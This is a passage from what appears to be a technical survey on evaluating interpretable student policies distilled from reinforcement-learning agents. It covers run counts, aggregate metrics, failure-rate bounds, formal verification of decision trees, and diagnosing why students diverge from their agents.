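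Recent guidance on training agents suggests how many training runs to use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls a result from a single seed an anecdote. *CRAX* (2026), a set of benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning, reports that the half-width of a 95% interval averaged about 90% of the mean score with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, three runs gave a narrower interval than 20 did, but only because the first few runs happened to agree.

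A handful of runs can also miss a type of outcome. In an example from *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, about 5% of DQN training runs on a navigation task ended very badly. A set of ten runs will include no bad ones about 60% of the time, which makes the average too high and the interval too narrow. Twenty runs were roughly enough to show the true variation here. The guide recommends tolerance intervals when individual policies matter. A tolerance interval estimates the range that contains, say, 90% of the policies a method produces, and unlike a confidence interval, it doesn't shrink toward zero width as runs are added.

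Robotics researchers also have to choose what counts as one sample. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) covers simulated factory robots that do one job after another without a reset, and it counts each whole run as one sample because each job starts from whatever state the last one left. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) recommends resampling objects when the claim is that a robot can handle new ones, so 1,000 attempts on five objects count as a sample of five.

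For a policy that succeeds half the time, *RoboLab* (2026) gives an interval of about ±30 percentage points around the success rate with 10 episodes and ±10 with 100. Comparing two policies takes more episodes. According to *Physical AI* (2026), distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 independent trials of each policy, at a 5% significance level and 80% power.

### Combining many tasks

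Researchers who test a method on many tasks usually want one overall figure, but a plain mean can be misleading. Suppose eight runs have normalised returns of 0, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 3.0. The mean is 1.03, which suggests that the students slightly outperform their agents, but only one student does.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. Here the remaining runs score 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, so the interquartile mean is 0.9. The median is also 0.9, but it usually varies more from one set of runs to another. On a set of 26 Atari games, it took 50 to 100 runs per game to make the uncertainty in the median score small, far more than most projects can run.

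Agarwal and colleagues use a stratified bootstrap to get an interval for the interquartile mean. It works like the resampling described earlier for episodes, but draws runs within each task before pooling them, so every task appears in every sample. In their checks, the method worked well with 10 runs per task, but the intervals were too narrow with three. The intervals also cover only the variation in the data, so if every run imitates the same agent, they don't account for how results would differ with a different agent.

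A performance profile shows the whole distribution. For each score τ, it gives the share of runs that did better, averaged over M tasks with N runs each:

F(τ) = (1/M) Σₘ (1/N) Σₙ 1{xₘₙ > τ}.

In the example above, 7 of the 8 runs score more than 0.5, 3 more than 0.95, and 1 more than 1. These counts show that one student did no better than random play, a result the interquartile mean leaves out.

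This omission matters for a student that will replace an agent. A method could produce a useless tree one time in five and still have a perfect interquartile mean. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* makes the same objection and gives examples of trained agents that flew off the screen in LunarLander or jumped off the cliff in every episode of a grid world. It describes the interquartile mean as most useful across tasks, where some are so easy or so hard that their scores reveal little about the method.

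### Choosing the best of many students

The best average return among many students is biased upwards, just as the best agreement score is. If Ḡₕ is the measured average of student h, then

E[maxₕ Ḡₕ] ≥ maxₕ E[Ḡₕ].

Suppose 80 students, as many as VIPER fitted for Pong, are equally good, and their scores are independent with a standard deviation of 100 points per episode. After 10 episodes each, the highest average score is about 77 points too high. After 100 episodes each, it is still about 24 points too high. The bias grows with the number of students and shrinks with the number of episodes.

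Testing the winner on new episodes removes the selection bias from its measured return. It doesn't show that the winner was the best candidate, or how well the method's next student would perform. To support a claim about the method, *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* suggests repeating the whole procedure, including selection, and reporting the spread of the results.

Agarwal and colleagues found a case in which this bias probably changed a published ranking. CURL, a method for learning Atari games from little data, appeared to outperform an older method, DER, but CURL's evaluation used maximum scores. When they scored DER the same way, it far exceeded CURL's published results. DER also did better in their own experiments, which used a common protocol for both methods.

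Multiple comparisons cause a related problem. If 15 students are all exactly as good as the agent and the evaluator tests each one separately at the 5% level, there is a 54% chance that at least one will appear to differ, assuming the tests are independent. The evaluator can correct for this by using a stricter level for each test.

### Forty thousand students

In the largest closed-loop comparison described here, Kohler and colleagues fitted about 40,000 students of 15 kinds on 16 tasks: linear policies, five sizes of decision tree, five sizes of oblique tree (which tests a weighted sum of variables at each node), and four sizes of small neural network. They ran each student for 100 episodes, normalised its return between the random policy's return and the agent's, and computed interquartile means with stratified bootstrap intervals.

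| Tasks | Methods compared | Fits per method and task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight classic control tasks, such as the cart and LunarLander | Cloning, DAgger, Q-DAgger | 50 | DAgger did better than cloning, and students almost always matched the agent |
| Four simulated MuJoCo robots | Cloning, DAgger | 10 | DAgger did better than cloning, but students fell short of the agent on average |
| Four Atari games, with object positions as inputs | DAgger, Q-DAgger | 5 | Q-DAgger did better than DAgger, but students fell short of the agent on average |

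The gaps in the table limit what we can learn about weighting. Q-DAgger needs the agent's action values and a short list of actions, so Kohler and colleagues could not use it with the robots' continuous actions. DAgger did better than cloning there, but we can't compare it with Q-DAgger. They didn't try cloning on Atari. In the classic tasks, Q-DAgger copied only DQN agents, while the other methods also copied PPO agents.

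All the agents came from a public collection, so repeating the fits shows how much the students vary but not how much the choice of agent matters. The averages also pool students of every size, including trees with only four nodes, so a low average doesn't mean no student could match the agent.

For the next comparison, Kohler and colleagues took the best student of each kind on each task and ran it for 100 new episodes, which avoids the selection bias described above. Some fairly readable students solved Pong, whose state has 20 numbers, and HalfCheetah, a running robot whose state has 17, but none solved Seaquest, whose state has 180. The number of state variables was the best predictor of how complex a good student had to be. This is only a rough guide, because there were just 16 tasks and Seaquest also has more actions than any of the other games.

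The return at which a task counts as "solved" is partly a matter of judgement. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the usual threshold of 3,800 was lowered to 2,000 because an available agent scored only 2,200. The published list also seems to have swapped two thresholds, giving 90 for MountainCar and −110 for its continuous version. No policy can score 90 in MountainCar, because every step subtracts a point.

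To compare returns at equal readability, one study used the time a policy takes to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of working out a single decision, and its size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. Every policy was first rewritten as plain Python with one operation after another. A linear policy for MountainCar, for example, becomes three weighted sums and a few comparisons. Without this rewriting, policies of the same kind got almost the same readability scores whatever their size.

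An evaluator can set a limit on size or time with these measures and compare the best return that each kind of student achieves within it. Trees took less time per action than neural networks, but a network could take up fewer bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters. By either measure, the best combination of return and readability came from a small neural network on LunarLander and from a tree on Pong. Students on LunarLander could be simplified up to a point without losing return.

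Processor time and file size don't show whether a person understands the policy, but leaving size out of the report makes a result look better than it is. Bastani and colleagues' tree for HalfCheetah earned 4,014 points, 96% of the network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes, too many for anyone to follow as a whole.

### Failures that tests miss

Suppose a student completes 50 test episodes without failing. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, a procedure for testing policies whose inner workings are secret, use an exact limit on the failure rate called the Clopper–Pearson bound. After N independent episodes with no failures, the upper limit at confidence 1 − δ is

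1 − δ^(1/N).

For 50 episodes and 95% confidence, this limit is 5.8%, close to the 6% from the earlier 3/n rule. A student that fails 5.8% of the time would complete 50 episodes without a failure about once in 20 attempts (0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). With one failure in 50, the limit rises to 9.1%. A two-sided 95% interval for no failures extends to 7.1%, the figure in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), so a report should state whether its limit is one-sided or two-sided. Lowering the one-sided limit to 1% requires 299 episodes without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% requires 2,995.

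A student that earns 500 in all 50 test episodes of the cart task could still fail in 5.8% of episodes over the long run. If every failure earned nothing, its expected return would be 471.

The result also depends on what counts as a failure. GS and colleagues count an episode as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds the safety limit, because a policy could otherwise avoid breaking any safety rule by ending every episode immediately. They also repeat the test with increasing noise in the policy's inputs and actions to find the conditions under which the failure rate stays acceptable.

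All these limits assume that the test episodes come from the same distribution as the episodes in real use. If a student fails only from unusual starting states, thousands of ordinary episodes may never include those states. The evaluator can choose difficult starting states or use a program that searches for failures.

### What a proof about a tree covers

Bastani and colleagues used such a program to find the start from which their 31-node tree for simplified Pong can lose, despite its perfect score in testing. The search worked because they could write the whole game, including the tree's actions, as a set of linear conditions. A state consists of five numbers: the ball's position and velocity, each with two components, and the paddle's position. The ball moves in straight lines and bounces without losing speed, and within each region of states, both the tree's action and the next state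 follow linear formulas. Bastani and colleagues used Z3, a program that decides whether a set of such conditions can all be true together, to find a start in the upper half of the screen from which the ball doesn't return there.

The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves at least 1 unit vertically per step, so it has time to go down and back up within 40 steps. If the ball always returns to the upper half, the same argument applies again from there, so checking 40 steps covers a game of any length.

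They found two separate repairs. One added a test at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in the troublesome region, and the other lengthened the paddle from 8 units to 9. After either repair, the solver found no start from which the tree loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

Their other two proofs, for the cart task, cover much less:

| Policy | What they proved | Model of the dynamics | States and times covered |
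|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired tree for simplified Pong | The paddle never misses the ball | The game's exact rules | Every start in the upper half with a vertical speed of 1 to 2, for any length of game |
| Three-node tree that moves the cart to the right | The pole stays above a set height | A linear approximation | Every start within 0.05 of zero, for the first ten steps |
| Three-node tree with a linear formula in each leaf | The cart and pole settle at rest, with the pole upright | A degree-5 polynomial approximation | At least every state within 0.03 of zero, for all later time |

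Ten steps is a small part of a 200-step episode. In the standard cart task, even a policy that always pushes the same way usually keeps the pole up for eight to ten steps, so a proof covering ten steps rules out only the quickest failures. Longer simulated episodes give better evidence about later failures, though only for the starting states tested.

The third proof is about stability. A policy is stable if the cart and pole approach a state of rest from any nearby state. The tree copied from the network was not stable, even though it earned the full 200 points. The reward requires only that the pole stay up, so a policy can earn all the points while the cart rocks from side to side indefinitely.

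For this proof, Bastani and colleagues used a controller of a kind engineers design from a model of the cart, and copied it into a tree whose leaves contain formulas for a continuous force. To prove stability, they looked for a function V(s) = sᵀPs, where P is a constant matrix. Like energy, V is zero at rest and positive everywhere else. If V falls along every path within some region, every path that starts there must end at rest.

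The proof took 3.9 seconds, but it applies to a polynomial approximation of the cart's real equations, with no bound on the approximation error. The box of states within 0.03 of zero has only 13% of the volume of the usual starting box, which extends to 0.05. The full region proved stable is larger than the small box, but the reported figures don't show that it includes every usual starting state.

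"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" couldn't prove anything about winning the real Atari Pong because it had no equations for the game. It instead measured how far the inputs could change before the tree's action might change, and found distances of 0.5 to 2.8 at five random states. Each measurement took under three seconds. For a neural network, a specialised tool took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and ran for an hour without finishing on the fifth.

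A check like this covers single decisions and needs no model of the dynamics. Another example, from Kohler and colleagues, is checking whether a lander's policy pushes downwards in any state close to the ground. This can reveal a dangerous action, but not whether the lander would ever reach that state.

### From the tree to the network

A proof about a tree may not hold for the network if the two act differently in even one state that the proof relies on.

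In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) copied the networks that control five to seven simulated drones into decision trees, which agreed with the networks on 97.9% of held-out examples. They then used PRISM, a program that calculates the probabilities of events in a random process, to check 18 properties of the trees. Sixteen held, including all five safety properties. The calculated chance of a collision was 0.3%, against a limit of 1%. When they ran the original networks in simulations, the results were within 0.6 percentage points of the calculated figures.

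They describe this as confirmation that the safety properties transfer to the networks. This is useful evidence, but it comes from running the networks and would be just as strong without the trees. At 2.1% disagreement, five drones would differ from their trees about 21 times in total over a 200-step episode, so the networks and the trees may often follow different paths.

The calculation for the trees also depends on estimates. Farooq and Iqbal represented each pair's neighbours with a statistical model fitted to 1,000 recorded runs, and they let each tree take a random action at a rate based on its errors. They don't claim that this treatment of errors is formally conservative, so it might understate the risk.

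For deterministic policies, the share of episodes with at least one mismatch, M, does provide a link:

P(the network fails) ≤ P(the tree fails) + M.

Suppose the tree provably never fails, and the network matches it at every step of 1,000 independent episodes. The 95% limit on M is then about 0.3%, and so is the limit on the network's failure rate. But because the network matched the tree, it didn't fail in those episodes either, so counting its failures directly gives the same limit without a tree or a proof.

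## Finding out why the student behaves differently

A student that earns less reward than its agent may be too small to represent a good policy, or it may be large enough but badly fitted. It may also lack information that the agent has, or it may have been trained to copy choices that the agent made arbitrarily. These causes need different fixes, and the evaluator can't tell them apart from the size of the reward gap. The evaluator can narrow them down by comparing the two policies' runs step by step, then changing one thing at a time and measuring the gap again.

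### Comparing whole runs

The evaluator starts both policies in the same state with the same random events and lets each control its own copy of the simulator. If both are deterministic, the timing of their first disagreement often helps locate the student's mistake. If the student's pole always falls within a few steps of the first disagreement, that disagreement probably caused the fall, and the evaluator can look up which test in the tree led to the disagreement. If the pole falls 200 steps later, the student probably made its damaging mistake after the two runs had diverged, in a state the agent may never have visited.

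When actions are continuous, the two policies usually choose slightly different actions even at the first step. The evaluator can instead record when their states first differ by more than a set amount, such as one degree of pole angle.

To compare where the policies spend their time, the evaluator can turn Bewley's comparison of state-action frequencies into a single number:

Δ = ½ Σ |d^agent(s, a) − d^student(s, a)|,

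where d(s, a) is the share of steps on which a policy is in state s and takes action a. Δ is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. When every reward lies between 0 and 1, the two expected returns can't differ by more than TΔ. In the earlier example of a student that never recovers from a mismatch, Δ is 0.37 and the loss is 37 steps out of 100, which is the most that this distance allows. A large Δ can also be harmless, since two drivers may take different roads and arrive at the same time.

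If the states are continuous, the evaluator has to sort them into bins, and chance alone then produces some distance between samples. With 200 equally likely bins and 1,000 independent observations from each policy, two samples from the same policy would have a Δ of about 0.25. The distance between two halves of the agent's episodes gives a baseline for judging the student's Δ. If there are too many variables for bins, the evaluator can train a classifier to tell the agent's steps from the student's. If the classifier is right 80% of the time on new episodes, with equal numbers of steps from each policy, Δ is at least about 0.6 (2 × 0.8 − 1).

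### Equal returns and different control signals

Two policies can earn the same return while treating the machinery very differently. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a master's seminar project, copied a neural network that balances a pole on a cart. The network can apply any force from −3 to 3, and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. They fitted a decision tree with at most seven levels, and gave it one extra input,

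urgency = θ + K θ̇,

where θ is the pole's angle, θ̇ is its angular velocity and K is a constant. A single test on this number lets the tree weigh angle and velocity together, which would otherwise take many separate tests. To include recoveries in the training data, they added random noise to the network's actions while recording.

The tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test episodes, and the network also earned the full 1,000 points. Given the same recorded states, the tree produced forces close to the network's. But when each controlled the system by itself, the network pushed smoothly and the tree switched rapidly between pushing left and right. With the tree, the pole swung between two positions instead of settling upright. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that this could wear out real hardware.

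The rapid switching probably comes from the tree's constant outputs. Suppose two neighbouring leaves output forces of +0.3 and −0.3, and the network would push with a force of 0.01. The tree's error is 0.29, which looks small on a plot of recorded states because it is only about 5% of the range of possible forces. But when the tree controls the pole, it pushes 30 times as hard as the network would, so the pole crosses the threshold between the leaves and the other leaf pushes it back.

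The study plots the forces but gives no figure for either the action error or the rate of switching. Both are easy to compute:

switching rate = (steps on which the force changes direction) / (T − 1)

average change = Σ |aₜ − aₜ₋₁| / (T − 1).

A force that alternates between +2 and −2 has a switching rate of 100% and an average change of 4, while for one that drifts slowly between +0.1 and −0.1, both numbers are close to zero. Reporting both numbers for each policy would show how the policies differ despite their equal returns.

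Al-Tamari and Kadour say that the pole swings to about 0.5 radians on each side and that it stays within a limit of 0.209 radians, which can't both be true. They call the result a mathematical proof of stability, but 50 simulated episodes with no failures only put an upper bound of about 6% on the failure rate.

A student with a formula in each leaf can change its force gradually. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) built such students for nine control tasks. The method divides the state space with slanted boundaries, fits a linear formula for the action in each region, and merges neighbouring regions when one formula fits both. On MountainCar with continuous force, two rules performed as well as the agent. The force was 0.8x + 0.4 in one region and 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9 in the other, where x and v are the car's position and velocity, rescaled from 0 to 1.

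The evaluation used two measures, the squared error in the student's actions on test data and the reward ratio, which is the student's return divided by the agent's. Each result is an average over nine students, three for each of three agents, and each student ran for 1,000 episodes. ORCAID's students did well on both measures. Ordinary trees and RuleFit, a rule-fitting method, sometimes earned less than 75% of the agent's reward.

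The two measures did not always rank the students in the same order. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues attribute this to small errors that build up until the student follows a different path. Their clearest example is a cart balancing two poles, one on top of the other, where a slightly wrong force can bring both down. A student with a low average error may therefore fail at this task, while a larger error on MountainCar may do little harm. If both returns are negative, a reward ratio above 1 means that the student did worse.

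### Handing control back to the agent

If the student starts well and finishes badly, the evaluator can let it act for the first k steps and the agent for the rest. Let H(k) be the average return. H(0) is the agent's return and H(T) is the student's, so the values in between show where the student loses return. The drop from H(k) to H(k + 1) is the average return lost by letting the student instead of the agent choose the action at step k, the same measure used earlier for single disagreements. One steep drop suggests a problem in a particular phase of the task, such as a lander's final approach, while a steady decline suggests errors throughout.

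The curve also shows whether the agent can repair the student's mistakes. In the 100-step example without recovery, the student loses 37 steps when it acts alone. If the agent takes over after step 50, the loss is still 31, because most of it comes from earlier mistakes that the agent can't undo. In the version where the student recovers after five steps, the same handover cuts the loss from about 5 steps to 2.5.

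Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) ran a test of this kind in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*. Unlike the trees described so far, theirs have an action at each node, and each path from the root is a possible plan for the next few steps. To build a tree, they simulated the agent many times from one starting state, grouped the simulated states by the agent's next action, and repeated this for each later step. They merged some of the rarer actions into other groups to keep the tree small.

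The experiment tested the trees on a grid with a goal and several traps, where a move went in the intended direction 90% of the time. Each tree guided the moves until it reached a leaf, and then the agent finished the episode. The experiment covered 2,500 trees for each setting.

| Maximum depth of the tree | Average depth of its leaves | Loss compared with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.3% ± 0.9 |
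| 5 | 3.5 | 2.9% ± 1.0 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 4.4% ± 1.0 |

The margins are one standard error. The loss grew roughly in proportion to how long the tree was in use, which suggests steady small losses rather than one bad step, although the margins are too wide to be sure. This also means that a shallow tree's good score is partly due to the agent, which took over sooner. The trees lost nothing when moves always succeeded.

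Between the first step and the handover, the agent chose its preferred action from those available at the next nodes. The test therefore measured how much the agent loses when the tree limits its choices, and a tree acting alone could lose more.

The evaluator can also reverse the order and let the agent start. If the student does well when it takes over at step 50 but badly from step 0, its problem is probably in the first 50 steps. If it does badly from both, the agent's good start doesn't help it.

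The evaluator can also divide control by state instead of by time, letting the student act only in states that lead to one chosen leaf and the agent act everywhere else. If performance drops far more with one leaf than with any other, the evaluator should look at that leaf first.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used a similar test to find faults in the agent. In a symmetrical task, a good rule for a robot bent to the left should also work, mirrored, for a robot bent to the right. They therefore took a rule from the student, mirrored it along one or more state variables, and let the mirrored rule override the agent wherever it applied. They ran each mirrored set of rules for 500 episodes and the agent alone for 1,500, and corrected for multiple comparisons. On Swimmer, a simulated robot with two joints, the mirrored rules improved on the agent alone in 61% of trials, by up to 4.2%. When a student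 outperforms its agent, this test can show that the agent failed to learn a symmetry.

### Changing one thing at a time

Comparing runs shows where a gap arises. To find the cause, the evaluator can refit the student after a single change.

| Change | If the gap closes | If the gap remains |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the student | A larger student is enough, but a better-fitted small one might also be | Size alone is probably not the cause |
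| Add states that the student visits, with the agent's actions | The earlier data left out states that the student reaches | The student can't fit those states, or the agent acts badly in them |
| Add recent observations and actions to the student's input | The agent was using history that the student lacked | Missing history is probably not the main cause |
| Imitate another agent with the same return | The original agent's arbitrary choices were hard to copy | The difficulty isn't specific to that agent |
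| Optimise return directly, at the same size | Imitation missed a better student of this size | Nothing certain, unless the method proves that no better student exists |

Each comparison needs several fits and an interval for the difference in return.

After adding states the student visited to the training data and refitting the student, the evaluator should measure its agreement with the agent on new episodes that the student controls. If agreement stays low, the student probably can't represent the agent's actions in both the old states and the new ones. If agreement rises but the return doesn't, the agent may act poorly in those states, or the few remaining mismatches may greatly reduce the return.

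The choice of which student states to add to the data also matters. ORCAID's version of DAgger keeps a new state only if the student's action is far from the agent's. For a single force between −1 and 1, the two actions must differ by more than 1, half the range. This concentrates the training on large mistakes and could leave out the small errors that topple a double pole, at least until they have grown into large ones.

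A tree without memory may be unable to copy an agent that has one. Suppose a cart agent receives only the position and the angle, but remembers earlier readings and uses them to work out the velocities. Whenever the pole is upright, the tree receives the same angle whether the pole is falling left or right. If the agent pushes left in half of these cases and right in the other half, the tree can't match it more than half the time, however many leaves it has. Giving the tree the previous angle too would show which way the pole is moving. In general, the best policy for a task with hidden information depends on the whole history of observations, as Kohler and colleagues point out in their study of direct tree training.

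The evaluator can estimate this limit before refitting anything. For each distinct input o that the student might receive, find the agent's most common action, and compute

highest possible agreement = Σ d(o) maxₐ P(agent takes a | o),

where d(o) is how often o occurs in the test data. If the result is 80%, no deterministic student with those inputs can agree more often on those data. The same calculation detects other kinds of missing information, such as a detail that appears in an agent's screen images but not in the list of object positions that the tree receives. A randomised agent also lowers the limit, so the evaluator should first make the agent deterministic or compare action probabilities.

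### The best tree of a given size

Enlarging a student can mislead the evaluator about why it behaves differently, because a poor method of fitting may need a large tree to do what a small one could. Ideally, the evaluator would know the best return any student of the same size can achieve.

Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, found this directly for small tasks. They wrote the task and the tree as one optimisation problem, in which x(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that the tree takes action a in state s. A solver then maximises

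Σ x(s, a) R(s, a),

subject to a balance condition for every state:

Σₐ x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′).

Here p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s. Under this condition, the visits to a state equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from other states. Further conditions require each internal node to use one test, each leaf to hold one action, and x(s, a) to be zero unless the tree takes action a in s. A state that the tree never reaches has an x of zero, so it adds nothing to the total, and adding a branch for it would not improve the total.

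They compared these trees with trees from VIPER on 13 tasks. VIPER imitated the best unrestricted policy, which they computed exactly. Every tree had at most three levels of tests, so at most eight leaves. In the table, 0 is the return of a random policy and 1 is the best possible return. Each score is the average of three runs of up to two hours each.

| Task | States | Imitation | Direct optimisation | Solver proved its tree the best of this size |
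|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation in three dimensions | 125 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Stock ordering for a shop | 101 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Frozen lake, 4 by 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | Yes |
| Frozen lake, 8 by 8 | 64 | 0.83 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Frozen lake, 12 by 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 | No |
| Computer network 1 | 256 | 0.88 | 0.92 | No |
| Computer network 2 | 256 | 0.59 | 0.58 | No |
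| Tree-shaped computer network | 128 | 0.57 | 0.70 | No |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 | No |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 | No |
| Traffic lights | 361 | 0.98 | 1.00 | Yes |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | Yes |

Vos and Verwer say that direct optimisation won on 11 of the 13 tasks, but that count includes three ties.

On the frozen lake, the policy has to cross a grid to a goal without falling into holes. The ice is slippery, so each move is equally likely to go in the intended direction or to either side. To find out why imitation did so badly on the largest lake, Vos and Verwer plotted the paths from 10,000 runs. The best unrestricted policy often went through the right-hand side of the lake, and the imitating tree used some of its eight leaves to copy the actions there. But the tree never reached that side, because it fell into holes on the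 left, where it had too few leaves to avoid them. The directly optimised tree used its leaves on the part of the lake that it crossed.

VIPER keeps states from the agent's first round and from earlier trees. These states probably still influenced the final tree, although it never reached them. Refitting the tree without them and checking whether the return rises would test this explanation more directly.

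The imitating tree scored 0.19 on this lake, a shortfall of 0.81. A directly optimised tree of the same size scored 0.68, so at least 0.49 of that shortfall came from the way the imitating tree was made. The remaining 0.32 may come from the size limit or from the solver running out of time. Adding a fourth level of tests raised the score for direct optimisation to 0.81 but left imitation at 0.19. Imitation had scored 0.30 with only two levels, so it did worse with a larger tree.

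The size test can mislead. On the smallest lake, the solver found a three-level tree that scored 0.96, while imitation scored only 0.67 with three levels. A fourth level raised imitation's score to a perfect 1.00, so an evaluator who tried only this change would conclude that three levels were too few.

Imitation does badly on XOR for a different reason, which is how the software builds the tree. In this task, the right action depends on whether exactly one of two numbers is above one half. The next state is random whatever the policy does, so the policy can't lead itself into unfamiliar states. The best policy is also simple enough to copy, since a two-level tree represents it exactly, but imitation scored only 0.13 with two levels. Standard tree-building software chooses one test at a time by its immediate benefit, and on XOR neither number is useful until the tree has tested the other.

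Vos and Verwer's comparison changes both the objective and the search, so the gaps on the other tasks may also have two causes. An evaluator could separate the two causes by using an exact solver to fit the tree that best matches the agent, then comparing it with the tree VIPER found.

The solver could not finish the tic-tac-toe problem, which had 61,239 variables and 218,175 constraints, in two hours. Its three-level tree scored 0.43, which must be below the best possible score, because the solver had already found a two-level tree that scored 0.61 and a three-level tree can always reproduce a two-level one. The method also needs the exact probability of every transition and the reward for it, while VIPER needs only a simulator. For a robot with continuous states, an evaluator would first have to build a simplified model, and the result would apply to that model.

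A tree can need to be much larger to copy a policy exactly than to earn the same return. In the navigation task, a program needed 68 tests to copy a policy without error, but a tree with seven tests earned the same return.

### When the agent chooses between equally good actions

In the two-by-two grid described earlier, an agent's arbitrary choices can decide whether a small tree can copy it. The ties allow eight perfect policies, because there are four choices at the goal, where the agent then stays, and two at the top left. A tree with one test can copy only two of these policies exactly. One is the policy of the tree described earlier, and the other goes right in the bottom row and down in the top row.

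Suppose the agent goes right from the top left and happens to choose left at the goal. It now uses three different actions, and a tree with two leaves can hold only two. Here are two trees that use the same test, run for 100 steps from each cell equally often:

| Tree | Agreement, counting each cell once | Agreement on the agent's states | Starts from which it reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
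| Right in the left column, down in the right | 75% | 1% | All four |
| Right in the left column, left in the right | 75% | 99.5% | Two of four |

The agent spends about 99 of its 100 steps at the goal, so its arbitrary action there dominates the data. The second tree copies that action and then moves back and forth along the top row forever if it starts there. Adding the student's own states to the training data wouldn't necessarily help. If this tree is run for another set of episodes, it visits the goal about twice as often as the top right cell, and "left" remains the majority action for the right column.

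Kohler and colleagues tested the effect of ties with 100 training runs. Nearly all the agents learned to act perfectly, regardless of how they broke ties. But when an agent broke ties by choosing the first action in its list, it usually went left at the goal, and DAgger and VIPER produced fewer perfect trees than when the agent broke ties at random. With exact action values, VIPER should avoid this problem, because all actions at the goal are worth the same and so VIPER gives the goal zero weight. But the learned values there probably still differed slightly.

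An evaluator can test for this cause by training several agents with different seeds or tie-breaking rules, checking that their returns are equal, and fitting a student to each. If only some of the students succeed, the agents' arbitrary choices affect how well a student can copy them. When the student is meant to replace the agent, the evaluator can keep the agent that is easiest to copy. A student meant to explain a particular agent needs another leaf instead, because changing the agent would defeat the purpose.

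### Why direct training often fails

These failures of imitation are a reason to train the tree directly, but without a known model of the environment, the learner has to find the tree by trial and error, and the results have often been poor. Vos and Verwer also tried a method that uses gradient steps to tune a tree of fixed shape, but left it out of their comparison because it did no better than a random policy.

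Kohler and colleagues studied the approach of Topin and colleagues on the same grid. The learner can move in four directions, ask whether it is in the left column, or ask whether it is in the bottom row. It sees only the answers it has received since its last move. A small reward for each question determines how readily it asks, and they set this reward so that the best deterministic policy was a tree with one test. Across many settings, Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns action values, found that tree in only 3% of runs. Learners often settled on repeating a single action forever.

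When the learner could also see which cell it was in, Q-learning found the best policy about 50% of the time. The moves and questions were the same, so the hidden information is the likely cause. After learning that it is in the left column, the learner can't distinguish the top cell from the bottom one. Going right reaches the goal immediately from the bottom cell, but from the top cell the learner needs another move. The estimated value of going right is therefore an average that depends on how often the learner is in each cell. When its policy changes, that average changes too, and estimates that were correct become wrong.

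Kohler and colleagues checked this explanation on a task where, as in XOR, the next state is random whatever the learner does, so the policy can't change how often each state occurs. The same algorithms consistently found the best tree on this task.

Kohler and colleagues also repeated Topin and colleagues' experiment on the cart, where the maximum return is 200, using trees with at most two levels of tests. Under the best settings they found, direct training averaged 139 with a modified version of PPO and 53 with a modified version of DQN. A typical tree from imitation scored about 185. Direct training sometimes produced trees that scored up to 175, but the most common ones scored 12 or less. Topin and colleagues had reported that direct training and imitation performed similarly. Their paper doesn't explain how they limited the depth of the trees, so Kohler and colleagues had to try several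 ways, which could partly explain why the two papers' results differ. The cart and tie-breaking experiments are in a supplement that may not have gone through peer review.

Kohler and colleagues recommend either imitation or direct training of trees with a fixed shape. Other researchers have made direct training of such trees work with extra stabilising measures. A low return from direct training is weak evidence that the student is too small. Only 32 trees with one test are possible for the grid (two possible tests and 16 pairs of actions), so trying all of them would find a perfect tree that Q-learning missed in 97% of its runs.

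## Testing explanations of single decisions and moments

An engineer may want to know why an agent made one decision, or which moments decided the outcome of an episode, without needing a copy of the whole policy. These explanations score the importance of each input feature (a number or pixel that the agent receives) or each time step. The evaluator can change the features or steps with the highest scores and measure the effect, or give the explanation to people and test what they learn about the agent. Because a list of scores isn't a policy, the evaluator can't run it in place of the agent or count how often it chooses the same action.

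### What a feature can influence

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, separate a feature's influence on the agent's action, on a prediction of its return, and on the return it actually earns. Their framework, SVERL, measures each influence with Shapley values, the credit-sharing rule that SILVER also used. Let v(C) be the action probability, predicted return or actual return when only the features in the set C are known. With n features, the credit for feature i is

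φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)],

summed over all sets C that leave out i. This is the average change in v when feature i becomes known, taken over every order in which the features could become known. The credits add up to the difference between knowing all the features and knowing none.

The definition of v depends on what the explanation is about:

- For the action, v(C) is the average probability of that action over the states the agent visits that share the known features.
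- For the predicted return, v(C) is the average prediction over the same states.
- For the actual return, v(C) is the expected return if the agent uses only the known features whenever it is in this state, and acts normally everywhere else.

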